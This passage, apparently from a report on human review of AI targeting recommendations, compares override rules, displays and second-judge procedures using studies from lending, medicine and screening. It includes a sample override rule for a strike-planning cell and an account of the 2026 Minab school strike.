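A similar rule could suit an air defence system that assigns targets to guns. Suppose software assigns two guns a different incoming rocket each. If an operator switches the first gun to the second gun's rocket, neither gun fires at the first gun's original target. The aviation rule is a poor model for a strike plan with an hour to spare, because there is less time pressure and usually no automatic coordination. If the plan involves several units, whoever changes one unit's part must tell the others before they act.

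### Whether to cap the number

Frequent overrides can defeat the purpose of a scoring system. In *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), the FDIC compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off. It sets no numerical limit, and it accepts that override rates may rise for a time while staff learn to trust a new system.

Some banks have apparently set their own override limits. In an online forum thread, *pricing and uw exception management for fl purpose*, a contributor describes a bank that allowed 15% low-side and 10% high-side overrides during a six-month trial, then cut the limits to 10% and 5% after analysing the results. According to an undated answer on BankersOnline, a trade website, some examiners informally treated override rates above 10% as a possible sign of discrimination. Both accounts are anecdotal, and neither gives evidence that the limits improved lending.

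No limit on overrides has been tested in probation either. Cohen and colleagues found only suggestions from the developers of risk tools, who recommend overriding at most 10% of assessments and perhaps no more than 2% or 3%. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff in Allegheny County overrode 39% of automatic recommendations to investigate, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). A 10% cap there would have forced staff to investigate many families against their judgment, including some whose high scores came from the database fault.

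A cap on overrides is most harmful when the software fails. If the software is right 90% of the time, perfect reviewers would override 10 of every 100 recommendations, and a 10% cap would allow all 10. If decoys cut its accuracy to 60%, the same reviewers would need 40 overrides, and the cap would force them to accept 30 wrong recommendations. A cap might also tempt staff to change the software's inputs until it recommends what they want. Cohen and colleagues warn that probation officers could do this if they lost the right to override.

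The numbers are safer to use as a signal for review. Staff who override more often than Schoeffer and colleagues' ceiling (20% for software with 90% accuracy) are either losing accuracy or working with software that has got worse. Holds should not count as overrides, because it is often worth pausing a plan that is probably right.

Too few overrides can also be a warning. The FDIC tells examiners to look closely at a bank that makes no exceptions, since its policy may be too vague for anything to count as one. In a headquarters, a lack of overrides may mean the staff has stopped checking. If software is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a staff that accepts 50 recommendations in a row has about a 99.5% chance of having accepted at least one error.

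### A sample rule for a command staff

This rule is for the planning cell described earlier, where a commander approves each strike. It is invented and nobody has tested it. The time limit and review figures are starting points, and the figures are based on software that is right about 90% of the time.

| | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | This rule covers planned strikes. Defence against incoming fire has its own rule. | With seconds to act and weapons that coordinate, following the software may be safer, as with TCAS. |
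| **Who** | Specialists may override in their own field and must have access to the source reports. If your own unit asked for the strike, pass the decision to the cell chief. | Allegheny's screeners caught errors by using the original records. Loan officers did worse with borrowers from their home towns. |
| **Stopping** | Anyone in the cell may hold a plan. | Stopping takes less knowledge than replacing, and a short wait usually does less harm than a wrong strike. |
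| **Replacing** | The weapons officer may replace a weapon, and the planner may replace a plan on the shortlist. State what each option would use up. The commander chooses the final plan. | Loan officers raised average profit partly by lending more, and made 43% of loans less profitable. |
| **Grounds** | To replace a recommendation, name a fact the software lacks, a faulty input, a contradiction in its output, or a conflict with the commander's orders. A hunch justifies only a hold. | New information and contradictions helped lenders. Probation officers often counted the same facts twice. |
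| **Compulsory checks** | Hold any plan with civilians near the target until a specialist has checked it. The check may confirm the plan. | Treating a listed ground as proof ruined the accuracy of probation risk levels. |
| **Record** | Write down your own choice before you see the software's. For each override, log the time, the recommendation, a reason code, one checkable fact with its source, and any replacement. Never delete the code. | Staff can check a fact even if the strike never happens. Deleted codes distort later comparisons. |
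| **Agreement** | A hold needs nobody's approval. Only the commander may go ahead despite an unresolved objection. | Extra work discourages sound overrides, so approval belongs where mistakes are hardest to undo. |
| **Time** | A hold lasts five minutes unless the cell chief extends it. The chief may lift it once the problem is gone. If time runs out, the objection goes to the commander and the strike waits. | Nobody can reverse a strike, and a clear default prevents one from going ahead through silence. |
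| **Changes** | Before a changed plan goes ahead, confirm that every unit involved has the new version. | At Überlingen, two crews followed instructions that did not fit together. |
| **Numbers** | There is no cap. The commander reviews the log if the cell replaces more than 20 of 100 recommendations, or accepts 50 in a row without a hold or an override. | A cap would block correct overrides when the software fails, but very high and very low counts are both warnings. |

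## Showing the recommendation so that it can be judged

The sample rule asks an officer to name something, such as a fact missing from the software's data, before replacing its recommendation. The officer can do that only if the screen shows what information the software had. The form and timing of a recommendation affect both *h*, the share of wrong recommendations that people reject, and *f*, the share of right ones that they reject. Many design choices move both rates in the same direction, as the briefing on automation bias did. If the software is right 90% of the time, a display that raises *f* by one percentage point has to raise *h* by more than nine points to improve accuracy. A display that lowers *f* by one point improves accuracy even if it also lowers *h* by several points.

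### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A planner who sees the software's plan first may spend the available time finding reasons it could work. Writing down their own plan beforehand lets the planner compare the two and see where they differ.

The person may be wrong in most of those disagreements. If the person is right in 75% of yes-or-no decisions, the AI is right in 90% and their errors are independent, the two will disagree in about 30 of every 100 cases, and the AI will be right in 22 or 23 of those. Deciding first therefore helps only if the person treats a disagreement as a reason to look at the case again.

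In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs meant to make people think about a problem themselves, which they called cognitive forcing functions. One made people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, another made them wait for the AI's answer, and the third showed it only if they asked. In an experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, such designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing its answer and explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

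*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes a similar trade-off. Designs that force people to engage reduce overreliance, but people like them less and some take longer. The paper proposes explaining the difference between the AI's choice and the one a person would probably make, and finds that this can improve people's own skill. Such explanations fit well with having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. If a weapons officer has already chosen a radar-guided missile and the software recommends an infrared one, explaining why infrared is better here would be more useful than a general account of the infrared missile's strengths.

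A headquarters that tries one of these designs should count false overrides as well as missed ones, in case the design just makes people reject more recommendations, good and bad alike.

### Showing the AI's confidence

Stated confidence should help people choose which recommendations to doubt. The reviewers who reject 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones raise accuracy by 14.5 percentage points when 65% of the recommendations are right, but lower it by about nine points when 99% are right. A calibrated display could show them which group they were reviewing, so that they left the 99% group alone.

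In the fact-checking experiment, participants who saw the AI's exact probability did no better than those who saw one of three rough levels. The most detailed evidence on what goes wrong when people use confidence figures comes from radiology.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probability for each condition and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. The AI received only the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each reading with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

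The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions narrowed the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but it did not improve their accuracy on average and slowed them down by about 4%. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's confident predictions that a condition was absent improved the radiologists' judgments, while its uncertain predictions made them worse. The AI also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but harmed the judgments of those who would otherwise have been confident that the condition was absent.

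Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to the way radiologists combined the two sources. A simplified version of their model is

final odds = own odds × *L*ᵇ

where *L* is the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times likelier its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. The exponent *b* is the weight the radiologist gives that evidence, and 1 is full weight. The radiologists gave it less than full weight. They also treated all of it as new, although the AI had drawn it from the same X-ray they had just read. This second mistake is correlation neglect.

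An invented case shows how these mistakes combine. A radiologist looks at a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 10%, or odds of one to nine. Taken alone, the AI's prediction would multiply those odds by six. But most of the AI's evidence is the same shadow, which the radiologist has already counted. The new evidence should multiply the odds by only 1.5, giving a 14% chance. The radiologist gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5), which multiplies the odds by about 2.4 and gives a 21% chance. So the radiologist underweights the AI and still overestimates the chance of disease. If the hospital orders further tests whenever the chance is above 20%, this patient will have tests that the 14% estimate would have avoided.

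Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI's recommendation too little weight would not by itself make decisions worse, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction, though not far enough. The harm comes from counting evidence twice, so a reminder to trust the AI more could backfire by increasing the weight on the part that people double-count. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds underweighting in a later experiment on AI advice, so it is not limited to radiologists.

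In one version of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI before reading them again with it. Their overall accuracy was close to that in the other versions, so there is no sign that forming a view first solved the problem. However, the researchers used this order to rule out memory effects rather than to test it as a remedy, and each version involved different radiologists.

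A simple response is to hide the predictions that do harm. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring model, the software can withhold its recommendation, which forces the manager to make an active decision. They cite research by Noti and Chen in which withholding some advice made people rely more on the advice they received, and could improve their accuracy. Planning software could likewise avoid naming a preferred weapon when its two best choices are nearly equal. This differs from deferral because the officer still decides every case, including those where the AI is confident.

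People's responses can also change as they get used to a system. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all. The radiologists may have made fewer wrong overrides over time, or fewer correct ones, so a headquarters should test a display again after staff have used it for a year.

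### Giving written reasons

An explanation can give a person something to check, or it can just make a recommendation more convincing. Language models can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so they are good at making recommendations convincing. Those reasons may not describe how the model reached its answer.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 proposals submitted to a competition for projects on unequal access to health care. They decided whether each proposal was good enough to go forward, using some factual criteria and some that called for judgment. The researchers randomly varied whether screeners worked alone, saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or saw the recommendation with written reasons.

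Screeners with AI were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than screeners without it. Written reasons made little difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass or found that a proposal failed a factual criterion. But on criteria that called for judgment, screeners followed GPT-4's recommendations 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. The experts were as susceptible as the other screeners.

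The reasons did not improve the decisions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports that, across 3,002 decisions from the experiment, screeners did better with either form of AI help than with none, but adding reasons brought no further improvement. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), the newest version of the research found that only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Reasons led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance. They also suppressed correct overrides by, in the paper's words, "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

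Written reasons lowered *h* where the AI wrongly recommended rejection. If they also lowered *f*, the benefit was too small to improve the decisions overall. This experiment is closer to staff work than the radiology one, because a proposal, like a course of action, has no certain right answer. However, it used an old model. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but its written reasons for the remaining ones might be more persuasive.

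Screeners who clicked around more when GPT-4 found a factual failing were more likely to override it, especially when it gave reasons. Looking more closely may have shown them that the reasons were weak, or they may have already disagreed and looked for support. If the first explanation is right, reasons can help people who check them.

Making explanations more or less persuasive does not seem to solve the problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that varied in persuasiveness. The explanations made people rely on the AI somewhat more but did not substantially change accuracy compared with the AI's predictions alone. The study also found some early evidence that the most persuasive explanations made decisions worse.

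Explanations can be valuable when they give people information to combine with their own knowledge. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as lenders using an AI's predictions of default. In one experiment, explanations complemented the participants' private information and improved their accuracy, but participants undervalued them. Few people may therefore read such an explanation if it is behind an optional button.

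Chan also found that people sometimes deliberately avoid explanations. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A commander under pressure for quick results might also prefer not to know that a plan ranks first because it accepts more risk to civilians. The screen should show that trade-off even if no one asks for it.

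The software's reasons for a strike plan should meet the same standard as an officer's log entry and state something a specialist can check. For example, a specialist can compare "The camera needs cloud above 3,000 metres, and the forecast is 4,000" with the pilot's report.

### One answer, several options or only warnings

The most direct form of advice did best in an experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It might have seemed safer for software to offer several courses of action, as staffs usually do for a commander. Physicians treating sepsis have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

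In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used software that finds the 100 past cases most similar to a patient's and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. They first checked it against the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the physicians' actual decisions. But that advantage disappeared for the kinds of patients physicians are most likely to want help with: those with abnormal results in many organ systems and those whose plausible treatments differed widely.

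The researchers then gave complex written cases like these to 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Each physician decided four to six cases, choosing among 14 to 16 treatments each time. The software gave each physician the same form of advice on every case except one, chosen at random, which had none. Five experts had already rated every treatment without seeing the software's advice, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that patient.

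| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommended treatment did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but none of the three forms of advice differed significantly from no advice. Showing one recommended treatment came closest, with a gain of nine percentage points. After adjustment for multiple comparisons, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the advice had no effect. The gain may be real, but another experiment would have to confirm it.

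Physicians improved substantially on poor recommendations, mainly by adapting them. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and counted how often physicians chose a treatment one step from the recommended one. When the recommendation was good, physicians who saw it chose an adjacent treatment 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for unaided physicians. When it was poor, they did so 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5%. Taken alone, the second difference could be due to chance, but the contrast between good and poor recommendations was clear. Physicians often kept the recommended fluids and changed the vasopressors.

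They still showed automation bias. The recommendation raised the share who chose exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. Their skill was in knowing when to make a partial change. A log that recorded only acceptance or rejection would count each partial change as a rejection and would not show that the advice had helped.

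The less direct forms did not encourage independent judgment, though their designers had hoped they would. Physicians who saw several options tended to pick one of them, whether the list was good or poor. Those who saw options to avoid were less likely to choose a listed treatment even when it was a good one. Some physicians commented that it was frustrating to get opposing suggestions with similar confidence, and 23 of those who saw warnings wanted to know what to do instead. A few physicians, mostly from the single-recommendation group, said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a simple recommendation let physicians give more attention to the case.

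With only six cases, the result may depend partly on which mistakes the software happened to make. A small change could fix a poor recommendation that was one step from an excellent treatment. A small change could also fix a strike plan with the wrong sensor, but no change of weapon or route would fix a plan to attack a decoy. The experts' ratings also measured the quality of decisions rather than whether patients survived.

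Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting people open more options. This is worth testing in software that presents plans. The planner would still write a rough plan first, then see one of the software's plans in full, followed by the shortlist and the sample of discarded plans. Physicians in the sepsis experiment did not have to write a rough plan before seeing the advice.

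### Showing what the AI knew, and when

Even a clear recommendation is hard to use well if people don't know what went into it. The convoy officer settled halfway between their own judgment and the software's, whether or not they had news of a broken bridge. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) calls this habit naïve advice-weighting. In an online experiment where participants predicted demand for 20 products, it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

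Suppose software predicts that a unit will use 100 tonnes of fuel. The logistics officer knows that extra vehicles are joining the unit, which will add 40 tonnes. Working from scratch, the officer estimates 150 tonnes. The unit will actually use 140, so the officer's estimate is 10 tonnes too high, and the average of the two predictions, 125, is 15 tonnes too low.

For a second unit, the software correctly predicts 100 tonnes. The officer has no extra information, estimates 110 and again averages the two figures, which gives 105. The ideal weight on the officer's own estimate was 80% for the first unit and 0% for the second, so no fixed weight would have been right for both.

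The officer would do better to start with the software's figure and change it only for what the software doesn't know. That gives 100 + 40 = 140 tonnes for the first unit and 100 + 0 = 100 for the second. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two ways to encourage this. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used cut their prediction error by 25%, even though the algorithm's workings stayed hidden. In another experiment, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards adjusting the prediction using only their private information, which cut error by 34%.

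The wording of the question can help with this. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it did not use, instead of asking for a complete forecast. It proves that when people's estimates contain random error, the narrower question leads to more accurate predictions. In the fuel example, the officer was right about the extra vehicles, and the ten-tonne error came from re-estimating what the software had already worked out.

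The same principle applies to choices that can't be averaged, such as those between two weapons or two target identifications. An officer who knows about cloud cover should change only the parts of the plan that depend on it and any other parts those changes affect.

To do this, the officer needs to see the software's sources and their dates. The experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues concerned which inputs an algorithm used, not their age, so the case for showing dates is an inference. It seems a safe one for a battlefield, where a fact in the system can already be out of date. At 14:00, a display for the camera plan might include these entries.

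| What the screen shows | How an officer could use it |
|---|---|
| Cloud: forecast issued at 06:00, no pilot reports | A pilot's report from 13:40 is new information and may justify an override. |
| Target position: drone image from 09:10 | If the intelligence officer relied on the same image, their agreement with the software adds little. |
| Tanker: available, according to last night's schedule | The logistics officer should check for changes before accepting the plan. |

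The list of inputs shown with a recommendation should be short, because a plan may draw on hundreds of inputs and an officer who has to read them all may read none carefully. The software could choose which inputs to show by changing one at a time and checking whether it still recommends the same plan. If heavier cloud would change the recommendation, the forecast and its date should appear at the top of the screen. The size of the fuel stock can be left off the short list if doubling it would change nothing. An officer should still be able to open the full list, since the software may be wrong about which inputs matter.

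## Using a second independent judge to settle disagreements

A better display helps people judge the AI's answer. Another approach hides the answer and has people judge the case itself. *Beyond AI advice* compares ordinary AI advice with a procedure of this kind called the *hybrid confirmation tree*:

1. A person and the AI each decide the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their decision stands.
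3. If they disagree, a second person who has seen no AI advice decides.

Suppose an intelligence officer identifies a vehicle as a missile launcher and the software classifies it as a fuel truck. A second officer studies the same reports, without seeing either answer, and concludes it is a fuel truck. The cell then treats the vehicle as a fuel truck, and neither officer has had to decide how far to trust the software.

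If *q* is each person's accuracy, *a* is the AI's, and their errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

*qa* + *q*(1 − *a*)*q* + (1 − *q*)*aq*

Suppose each person is right 75% of the time and the AI 85%, and a second, independent person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. The first person and the AI are both right in about 63.8% of cases. The AI is wrong but both people are right in about 8.4%, and the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right in about 15.9%. The final decision is therefore right 88% of the time, three percentage points more often than the AI alone. The first person and the AI disagree in 32.5% of cases, so 1,000 decisions take 1,325 human judgments.

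The procedure works like a majority vote among two people and an AI that skips the last vote when the first two match. The AI's answer is therefore rejected only if both people contradict it. With independent errors, they reject *q*² of its wrong answers and (1 − *q*)² of its right ones. By the break-even test, the tree does better than the AI alone if

(*q*/(1 − *q*))² > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If two people are each right 75% of the time, the left side is 9, which is the break-even ratio for an AI that is right 90% of the time. If the AI is more accurate than that, letting the same two people override it lowers accuracy.

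Shared errors shrink the gain quickly. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to include shared errors, using Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as their accuracy would produce by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If kappa is 0.3 both between the two people and between the first person and the AI, the first person and the AI agree in 77% of cases instead of 67.5%. The tree's accuracy falls from 88% to 82.5%, which is worse than the AI alone. In 1,000 cases, the two people correct 53 of the AI's errors instead of 84, and reject 78 of its right answers instead of 53. In this example, the advantage over the AI disappears once kappa reaches about 0.16.

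### How it compared with AI advice

*Beyond AI advice* reused 10 datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The decisions were about skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, possible deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and the risk that an offender would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had worked without AI. They compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

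The tree was more accurate on all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 on average). The smallest gain, on beer reviews, could easily be due to chance. Between 20% and 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker.

Nobody tested the procedure live, and people might behave differently in practice. The tie-breakers whose judgments were recorded had seen an ordinary mix of cases. In live use, a tie-breaker would see only disputed cases and might become too suspicious, like the radiologists who read a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. The first person might also take less care, knowing that a colleague would settle any disagreement.

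Explaining the AI's advice did not usually make it work as well as the tree. The tree did better than 11 of the 16 versions of explained advice, about as well as two and worse than three. All three losses came from an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so a person breaking ties would do little better than a coin toss. Three of the 11 wins are weak evidence, because in those versions people saw highlighted words or example reviews but not the AI's answer. Among the 13 versions that included a recommendation, the tree did better than eight.

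The tree's accuracy depends heavily on the tie-breaker's skill. In the five studies where the same people worked both with and without AI, the researchers sorted them into low, middle and high performers. A middle performer did 9.7 points better in the tree than with AI advice if the tie-breaker was a high performer, but 3.3 points worse if the tie-breaker was a low performer. By the formula, accuracy is the same whichever of the two people goes first. It therefore makes sense for a headquarters to put its best analyst second, to handle only the disputed cases.

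### Why tie-breakers did better than advised people

Across the datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the first person disagreed. People who received its advice switched to the correct answer in only 34% of these cases, while tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71%. In another 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the first person was right. People who received advice kept their correct answer in 80% of these cases, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer in only 47%.

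These rates give a rough comparison with the AI working alone. Per 1,000 decisions, the AI is right in 210 disagreements and wrong in 130.

| Procedure | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers rejected | Net change from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises one person | 104 | 139 | −35 |
| Confirmation tree | 61 | 61 | 0 |

By this estimate, the tree gains 3.5 percentage points over advice, a little less than the measured gain of 4.45. The rates are rounded averages, and for four datasets the researchers had to compare separate groups to infer how often people changed their minds.

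People who got the AI's advice after answering mostly kept their first answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend, so they rejected far fewer of the AI's correct answers. But when the AI was wrong, tie-breakers were right only 47% of the time, compared with 71% for the people who had answered first, which suggests that tie-breakers tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

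The tree only matches the AI in this estimate, and it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets Berger and colleagues tested, which covered skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. It beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. So the case for the tree is strongest where law or policy requires a person in every decision, or where nobody trusts the AI enough to let it decide alone.

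### What breast screening shows about the cost

Breast screening has long used a similar procedure without AI. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is for two people to read each mammogram and for a third, called an arbiter, to read it if they disagree. In the United States, one reader is the norm.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens when AI replaces the second reader. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, and had 22 readers work in pairs to arbitrate the cases that needed it. The AI arrangement found 49.2% of cancers and the human one 48.0%, and they correctly cleared 96.8% and 96.5% of the women without cancer. (The shares of cancers found are low because the count includes those that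 came to light up to about three years later.)

The share of cases sent to arbitration rose from 7.6% to 11.6%. The AI had taken over one person's work, so total reading time still fell by an estimated 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. A headquarters where one officer checks each identification would not save time this way, and the tree would add a second officer's time in perhaps a fifth to a half of cases.

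The arbiters also overruled the AI when it flagged 93 women who did have cancer. The original readers had missed 80 of these cancers, which were found between screenings or at the next round. Some of these rejections were reasonable, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases with a recorded tumour position. Unlike the tie-breakers in the tree, the arbiters had apparently seen the AI's assessment, since they rated it.

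Hiding earlier answers may not always help. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* suggests that second readers who can see the first reader's decision copy some of the recalls, so those cases never reach an arbiter. But in an experiment by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers who saw the first reader's marks corrected more mistakes when they knew whether a person or an AI had made the marks (19.1% against 13.6%). Their odds of correcting a mistake were also about twice as high for the AI's mistakes as for a person's. If people must see an earlier answer, it seems better to tell them where it came from.

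### When a wrong action would be catastrophic

The tree protects less well than advice when the AI is wrong. In those cases, the tree's final answer was right about 12 percentage points less often than people advised by the AI, and 17 points less often than people working without AI. If one person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody else looks at the case.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes a stricter safeguard for nuclear weapons, the two-person rule, which requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action. The rule covers the handling of weapons but not the decision to use them, which belongs to the president alone. The United States Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) allows exceptions in an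 emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security.

Under this kind of two-person control, either person can stop the action, but neither can force it through, much like the EU's two-person check on biometric matches. A disagreement therefore stops the action, whereas in the tree a person who agrees with the AI can outvote one who does not.

Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 strikes, 150 of them wrong, and each of two people correctly judges 75% of the sound strikes and 75% of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

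| Procedure | Wrong strikes that go ahead | Sound strikes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI every time | 150 | 0 |
| Confirmation tree | 66 | 53 |
| Both people must approve | 9 | 372 |

If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the tree is best. If a wrong strike is more than about six times as bad as blocking a sound one, requiring both people to approve does less harm than the tree. The threshold for a single override also depends on how bad each mistake is relative to the other.

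Berger and colleagues point out that designers can adjust the tree between these extremes by changing how much evidence the AI needs before it answers "yes". An AI that always answers "no" turns the tree into a rule that both people must say "yes". A headquarters could therefore make its software slower to classify a vehicle as hostile, so that doubtful targets need two human votes. One of the London screening centres has another safeguard: it arbitrates every recall, even when both readers agree on it. The military equivalent would be to have a second officer check every "hostile" identification but let an agreed "civilian" stand.

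### When a commander should use it

The tree works well for frequent questions that have a few fixed answers, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher or a decoy. It works poorly for choosing a whole course of action, because two officers and an AI may produce three different plans, leaving no majority. Berger and colleagues expect similar benefits for open-ended problems, but they tested only choices between two answers.

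A commander should prefer a second independent judge to a simple override when staff are good at the task itself but poor at judging the AI's advice. The commander can test for this by having officers answer some past cases without the AI and others with its advice, then combining the unaided answers with the AI's, as the researchers did. If the staff are close to guessing, as with the hotel reviews, a tie-breaker will not help. There must also be time for a second judgment, and the second officer should have different sources where possible, since two people who rely on the same false report will probably make the same mistake.

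A simple override is better when one person knows a decisive fact. If a pilot has told the weapons officer about cloud over the target, a second officer who breaks the tie without hearing the report may side with the software and outvote the weapons officer. The cell can reduce this risk by giving the second officer the pilot's report and the weapon's specifications, but not revealing which missile the software or the weapons officer chose.

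## Overriding under time pressure and high volume

Opening a source report, holding a plan and asking a second officer all take time. An override rule that allows all three can still fail if recommendations arrive faster than people can examine them.

### How many minutes each review gets

A headquarters can estimate the time for each review by dividing its staff's working time by the number of reviews:

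minutes per review = (reviewers × minutes each works) ÷ (recommendations × reviews of each)

Suppose a hypothetical headquarters has 1,000 recommendations that each need three reviews, and 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours. The reviewers have 14,400 minutes for 3,000 reviews, or 4.8 minutes per review.

These figures also overstate the time available for each review. If meals, briefings and handovers take up a quarter of the shift, reviewers have 3.6 minutes for each recommendation. If half of the recommendations arrive in the last three hours, reviewers have 2.4 minutes for each of those, even if nobody takes a break.

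Overriding a recommendation usually takes longer than accepting it, because the reviewer has to find a fact that justifies the override. If reviewers hold 100 of 1,000 recommendations and each hold takes half an hour of someone's work, the holds use 3,000 minutes and leave 3.8 minutes for each ordinary review. Reviewers who override therefore take time from their colleagues, who may start to resent it. Reviewers may then stop overriding, even though the rule still allows it.

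The same staff could instead give each recommendation one review of 14.4 minutes. If it takes ten minutes to find a recent satellite image and compare it with an old one, a single long review could catch a change that three short ones would all miss. Several reviews are worth having when the reviewers use different sources. Three people who each independently catch 60% of wrong recommendations will together catch about 94%. If all three read the same record and the mistake is in that record, they may catch no more than one person would.

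US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The first day's rate was about three times the average for the whole period. The main targeting software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and rank targets. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier case in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. When so few people handle the same amount of work, each has far less time for each target.

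No public account gives the number of reviewers or the minutes they spent on each target in Iran, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation with real figures. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein calls the time for review "exceedingly small". But Kahn and colleagues judge that early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people to target in Gaza, were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept.

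### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, though other counts differ somewhat.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reports. Much of the public account therefore comes from unnamed officials involved in the internal investigation. Outsiders have checked some of it. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the neighbouring military base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. A Reuters investigation cited by Military Times found that the school also had its own website.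 In September, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

According to the officials, the failure began with an outdated record. US intelligence had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility back when it was part of the base, and nobody later corrected the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the central target database as a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

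In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and logged remarks about it. But the analyst's system was not connected to the main database, so the remarks did not reach the people choosing targets seven years later.

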